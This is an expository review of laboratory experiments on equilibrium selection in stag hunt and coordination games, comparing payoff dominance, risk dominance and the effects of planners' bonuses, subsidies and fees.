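| 0 (Stag–Hare game) | 0.75 | 110 | 60% | 56% | 0%, 100% |
| −1 | 0.80 | 80 | 41% | 13% | 0%, 50% |

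In the Stag–Hare game, 60% of subjects chose Stag in the first round, whereas payoff dominance predicts 100% and risk dominance predicts 0%. With 60% of the others choosing Stag, Stag earned less on average (2.4) than Hare (3).

By round 8 the average had hardly changed, but the sessions had diverged widely. Everyone hunted stag in at least one session, and nobody did in at least one other. Experienced groups can therefore settle on either equilibrium of the same game, and a planner who knows only the payoffs can't predict which.

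Payoffs still strongly affect what people choose. Stag became more common with experience when it required a confidence of 1/2 or less, and much less common when it required 4/5. The second and fourth rows differ in the same way as the Stag–Hare game with and without a promise of 2 to a lone stag hunter. By round 8, 90% chose Stag in the safer game and 56% in the riskier one. This suggests such a promise could work well, but no planner made one in these experiments, and subjects might react differently to a promise than to an ordinary payoff.

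Across all the experiments, the share choosing Stag rises with the size of Stag's basin of attraction, which is 1 minus the confidence needed. The relationship is weak in round 1 and strong by round 8. But most of the games had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, so the pooled data provide little evidence about games in which Stag is risk dominant. The experiments also differed in design. Among games with a basin of 1/5, subjects chose Stag more often when they could expect to meet the same partner more times.

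### Sixteen games on one screen

Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with a wider range of payoffs. In each of 15 rounds, 70 subjects played 16 stag hunts at once against a partner they never met again. Each player got 90 if both chose Stag and 60 if both chose Hare. The payoffs when they chose different actions varied between games, as these six examples show.

| Hare against Stag | Stag against Hare | Confidence needed to play Stag | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
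|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

Risk dominance predicts the direction of learning in most of these games, but not in the third, where Stag is risk dominant yet only 40% chose it by the end. In the fifth game, half still chose Stag, even though it is the better choice only for a player who puts the probability that the other will choose it at 0.8 or more. Subjects may have cared about the size of the possible loss as well as the ratio that determines this threshold. When the other player chooses Hare, a player who chooses Stag gets 20 less than by choosing Hare in the fifth game, but 40 less in the third.

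Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the results. Another group of subjects earned points that counted as chances of winning a fixed prize, so anyone trying to maximise their chance of winning should have cared only about average points. By the last round, their choices did not differ significantly from those of the first group in any of the 16 games. In theory, risk aversion can change which equilibrium is risk dominant, as Pease and Whitmeyer warn, but it didn't matter much here.

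Whether subjects played one game or many mattered more. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave 134 new subjects just one of two games from the set, Stag was much more common than when people played the same game alongside 15 others. In one of the two, the fourth game in the table, the share choosing Stag was high and rising when the game was played alone, even though Hare is risk dominant. Adding three more actions to the single game did not reproduce the difference, so the difficulty of thinking about 16 games may not be the reason for it. A selection rule based only on a game's payoffs cannot explain why other games on the screen affect play.

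### Separating the two rules

In many stag hunts, changing a payoff affects both payoff dominance and risk dominance. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, used separate measures of how strongly a player's own incentives favour an action and how much the action benefits the other player. Subjects made one-off choices without learning the results, and reported what they expected others to do. Payoff dominance and risk dominance each affected their choices independently. Differences in these expectations explained the effect of risk dominance and most of the effect of payoff dominance.

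The earlier bonus of 2 to each hunter whose partner hunts hare changes no best response, but hunters who expect it to make others choose Hare may switch to Hare themselves. Jagau's experiment did not test a planner's payments, but its results suggest that a planner shouldn't assume such payments are harmless.

The two rules can also both fail to predict play in the same game. *Why do experimental subjects choose an equilibrium which is neither risk nor payoff dominant* (Keser and Vogt, 2000) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which only half the subjects chose the action that both rules favoured. Giving one rule priority over the other can't explain this, because the order makes no difference when they agree. Keser and Vogt propose a modified version of risk dominance to explain the result. The result is a serious problem for Harsanyi and Selten's theory as a description of behaviour,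 but it comes from a single game, and in the pooled stag hunts most people chose Stag when both rules favoured it.

Rigos (2022) tested a condition similar to one behind global games. Two players decided whether to invest, and a small change in what they saw on the screen led them to respond to the state either gradually or with a jump. A payoff matrix would not show this change. The theory predicts only the risk-dominant equilibrium if the probability of investing changes gradually with the state, and several equilibria if it can jump. Subjects who responded gradually played close to the risk-dominant equilibrium, as predicted. Those who jumped played closer to the payoff-dominant one, and Rigos found no sign of multiple equilibria.

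### Threshold games with four players

Some of the strongest evidence against risk dominance comes from larger groups. Bolle (2017), in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection*, studied games in which four players each decide whether to pay a cost, and all four benefit if enough of them pay. When all four have to pay, the game is a stag hunt. In each of 54 sessions, eight subjects played 32 rounds in groups that changed every round. Eight of those rounds were stag hunts.

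In two versions of the stag hunt, each player's cost was 40% of their benefit, and about 75% of subjects cooperated. In the other two, this percentage differed between players, and more than 90% cooperated. According to Bolle, risk dominance and global games predict that nobody cooperates in any of the four.

The lower figure is the better evidence. In a global game, two hunters hunt stag if the probabilities they each need that the other will do so add up to less than 1. With four players, the same reasoning applies to the probability each needs that all three others will pay, which is the ratio of cost to benefit. These ratios add up to 1.6 in the first two versions, so the theory clearly predicts no cooperation. In the other two they add up to 1.05 and exactly 1, so small changes could reverse the prediction.

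The result for risk dominance is even less clear. Harsanyi and Selten's calculation gives a cut-off of 0.38 for three identical hunters and about 0.32 for four. The second cut-off is below the 0.4 in the first two versions, so the calculation predicts no cooperation in them. But it selects full cooperation in the versions with unequal ratios, contrary to what Bolle reports. The 75% figure is therefore evidence against risk dominance, but the 90% figure is not.

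Harsanyi and Selten's full theory does better than risk dominance alone because it puts payoff dominance first and so predicts full cooperation in the stag hunt. Bolle estimates that the full theory describes 40% of subjects across all the thresholds in the first two versions. Bolle's own explanation is that people disagree about the right way to play. Most choose an efficient equilibrium that also seems fair, some care only about efficiency, and small minorities always pay or never pay.

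These results don't show that groups usually cooperate. Bolle cites an experiment by Feltovich and Grossman with groups of two to seven, in which only about a third of players contributed when they couldn't communicate, whatever the group's size. The four-player results also don't directly test risk dominance in two-player games, where it has the most theoretical support.

### Predictions across many games

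An experiment on one game can't show how well a selection theory works in general. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, defined a family of 883,320 games and drew 1,500 at random. In each game, two players choose a whole number from a range and earn points for their own choice, plus a possible bonus that depends on both choices. For example, they might choose between 5 and 14, earn two points less than their number, and each get 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 6. The final data contain one choice from each of 4,249 people.

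Manning and Horton computed each game's equilibria and picked one using a version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, restricted to symmetric equilibria. They compared the procedure's predictions with those of several alternatives, including a cognitive hierarchy model and tuned AI agents. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that some people choose at random and others respond to less sophisticated players. The AI agents were copies of the language model GPT-4o instructed to reason about the opponent to different depths, in proportions that fitted data from an earlier experiment.

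The table shows how much probability each method assigned to people's actual choices, relative to a method that treats every number as equally likely. The figures are geometric averages calculated from the published comparisons.

| Method | Probability relative to uniform guessing |
|---|---|
| Tuned AI agents | 1.22 |
| Uniform guessing | 1.00 |
| Harsanyi–Selten equilibrium | 0.88 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 0.82 |
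| AI agents without special instructions | 0.79 |
| One action picked at random | 0.29 |

Harsanyi and Selten's theory did slightly better than the cognitive hierarchy model, which has a good record of predicting first choices, but worse than uniform guessing. Losing to uniform guessing is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the scoring severely penalises confident mistakes. Manning and Horton assumed that people follow the selected equilibrium 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random. In a game with ten options, a theory that predicts a single number then beats uniform guessing only if at least 43% of people choose that number, so it can identify the most popular choice and still score badly.

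The study also tests more than equilibrium selection. In 467 games there was only one symmetric equilibrium, so the procedure had nothing to select, and a wrong prediction would be a failure of equilibrium itself. People also chose only once, without a chance to learn. The results are a good reason not to rely on the theory to predict inexperienced players' first choices in an unfamiliar game, but they provide little evidence about which equilibrium experienced players reach in a stag hunt.

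### Bonuses that lift groups out of a bad equilibrium

Payments can also affect behaviour in ways that a selection rule doesn't predict. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied groups of four "employees" who chose how many hours of effort to make, from 0 to 40 in steps of 10. Each employee's payoff was

200 − 5 × own effort + *B* × lowest effort in the group,

where *B* is the bonus rate. Any common level of effort is an equilibrium, and higher levels pay everyone more. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds, and everyone saw all four effort levels after each round.

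The bonus rate was 6 for the first ten rounds. An employee who raised their effort from 0 to 10 lost 50 if anyone else stayed at 0, and gained only 10 if all three others did the same. The lowest effort was 0 in 71% of cases. Brandts and Cooper then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in different groups.

| Bonus rate | Probability needed that all three others follow | Firm's profit at full effort |
|---|---|---|
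| 6 | 0.83 | 1,540 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 1,220 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 900 |
| 14 | 0.36 | 260 |

The increases improved coordination, but the large ones worked no better than the small ones. Stopping the game and announcing the same rate again had no such effect, so the improvement wasn't just the result of a fresh start. When Brandts and Cooper later cut the rate from 14 to 10 or back to 6, groups that had reached a higher level of effort mostly stayed there for the remaining ten rounds. For a firm whose employees were all making full effort, cutting the rate from 14 to 6 raised its profit from 260 to 1,540.

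None of these bonuses was large enough to change which equilibrium maximises the potential. The game's exact potential is *B* times the lowest effort minus 5 times the sum of all four efforts. If everyone makes the same effort *E*, the potential is (*B* − 20)*E*, so it is highest at zero effort unless *B* is above 20. Even the smallest increase in *B*, to 8, helped groups leave the zero-effort equilibrium that potential maximisation selects.

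Brandts and Cooper think the bonus worked mainly by prompting everyone to try again at the same time. Some employees raised their effort sharply, and others followed once they saw this. This explains why the size of the increase in the bonus made so little difference. The effect also depends on the groups staying together, because an employee who accepts a loss now can benefit if the others follow later. The experiment is good evidence that a temporary payment can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show how large a payment strangers would need in a single round.

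The number of players also affects which equilibrium they reach. In similar experiments that Brandts and Cooper cite, groups of 14 to 16 fell to the lowest effort within ten rounds, while pairs almost always reached the highest. A planner dealing with two people who meet repeatedly may not need to pay them.

### Subsidies for some of the players

The effect of a temporary payment doesn't always last. Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, had groups of six choose between A, a costly protective measure, and B, doing nothing. One application is airlines deciding whether to screen luggage, since each is also at risk from bags transferred from the others. In the version without chance, a player's total loss depended on how many of the other five chose A:

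| Others choosing A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from A | 99 | 91 | 81 | 68 | 52 | 32 |
| Loss from B | 80 | 75 | 69 | 61 | 52 | 40 |

Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B. In the random version, players faced the same average losses, but part of each loss was a chance of losing 100. The 288 subjects played in 48 groups, which stayed together for two sessions of 20 rounds each. About half of the groups had a subsidy only in the first session, and the others had it only in the second. In each round with the subsidy, two players drawn at random got 22 for choosing A, which made A the better choice for them whatever the others did.

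Over the first session, the subsidy raised the share choosing A from 64% to 74% in the version without chance, and from 71% to 79% in the random version. After the subsidy ended, the share fell to 68% in the version without chance and stayed at 79% in the random version. Groups differed widely, so the next table counts them by their play in the last five rounds of a session. "Mostly A" means that at least five players chose A on average, and "mostly B" means that no more than two did.

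| | Mostly A | In between | Mostly B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No chance:** other groups, before their subsidy | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| **No chance:** during the subsidy | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| **No chance:** after the subsidy | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| **Random:** other groups, before their subsidy | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| **Random:** during the subsidy | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Random:** after the subsidy | 6 | 5 | 1 |

In the version without chance, the subsidy kept most groups away from the bad equilibrium but did not move more of them to the good one. Once it ended, the groups split between the equilibria in exactly the same proportions as the other groups had before their subsidy. In the random version, more groups reached the good equilibrium, and their number did not fall after the subsidy ended.

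Gong and colleagues suggest that the subsidy crowded out other reasons for choosing A. In the version without chance, 43% of players thought the lower cost was the only reason to choose it, compared with 22% in the random version. Most players in the random version saw A as the safer option, so they still had a reason to choose it after the payments stopped. That makes the result hard to apply to the Stag–Hare game, where Stag is the riskier action.

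The subsidy also had little effect on the players who didn't receive it. Subsidised players chose A 91% of the time. If that figure held in both versions, the other players chose A about 66% of the time in the version without chance and 73% in the random version, only about two percentage points more than in groups with no subsidy. Gong and colleagues find a difference after statistical adjustments, but most of the increase in the averages came from the subsidised players.

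### Unequal payments

Gong and colleagues paid only two of the six players, which was not enough for a full divide-and-conquer scheme. An unsubsidised player who expected only those two to choose A would still do better with B, losing 69 instead of 81. To make A the only equilibrium in the version without chance, the planner would have to offer four players 19, 16, 12 and 7, or 54 in total, plus tiny sums to break ties. Gong and colleagues offered 44 in total. The weak response of the unsubsidised players is therefore not evidence that divide and conquer fails.

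The 91% figure does point to a practical weakness in divide and conquer. The scheme relies on the second player being sure that the first will choose the dominant action, but people don't always choose it. If the second hunter in the Stag–Hare game thinks the first is only 91% likely to hunt stag, the highest fee they will accept is 4 × 0.91 − 3 = 0.64. At the full fee of 1, any doubt makes them hunt hare.

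Such doubts might help explain why divide and conquer did worse than subsidies based on risk dominance in Heijmans and Suetens's experiments, which compare the two more directly. In theory, divide and conquer has the advantage of working whichever selection rule the players follow, but this advantage is smaller in practice if they don't trust each other to recognise a dominant action.

### Fees that leave incentives unchanged

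A planner may be able to improve coordination by charging every player a fee. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment by Cachon and Camerer (1996) in which subjects reached an equilibrium with higher payoffs when they had to pay to enter. The fee was the same whatever they did, so it changed neither their best responses nor the ranking of the equilibria. But it meant that subjects would lose money in some equilibria, and they seem to have expected each other to avoid those.

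A compulsory fee of 3.5 would have a similar effect in the Stag–Hare game. Each hunter would net 0.5 at Stag–Stag and −0.5 at Hare–Hare, so Stag–Stag would be the only equilibrium without a loss. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts any change in behaviour. The fee would also put the hunters' money at risk, because a hunter who chose Stag alone would lose 3.5.
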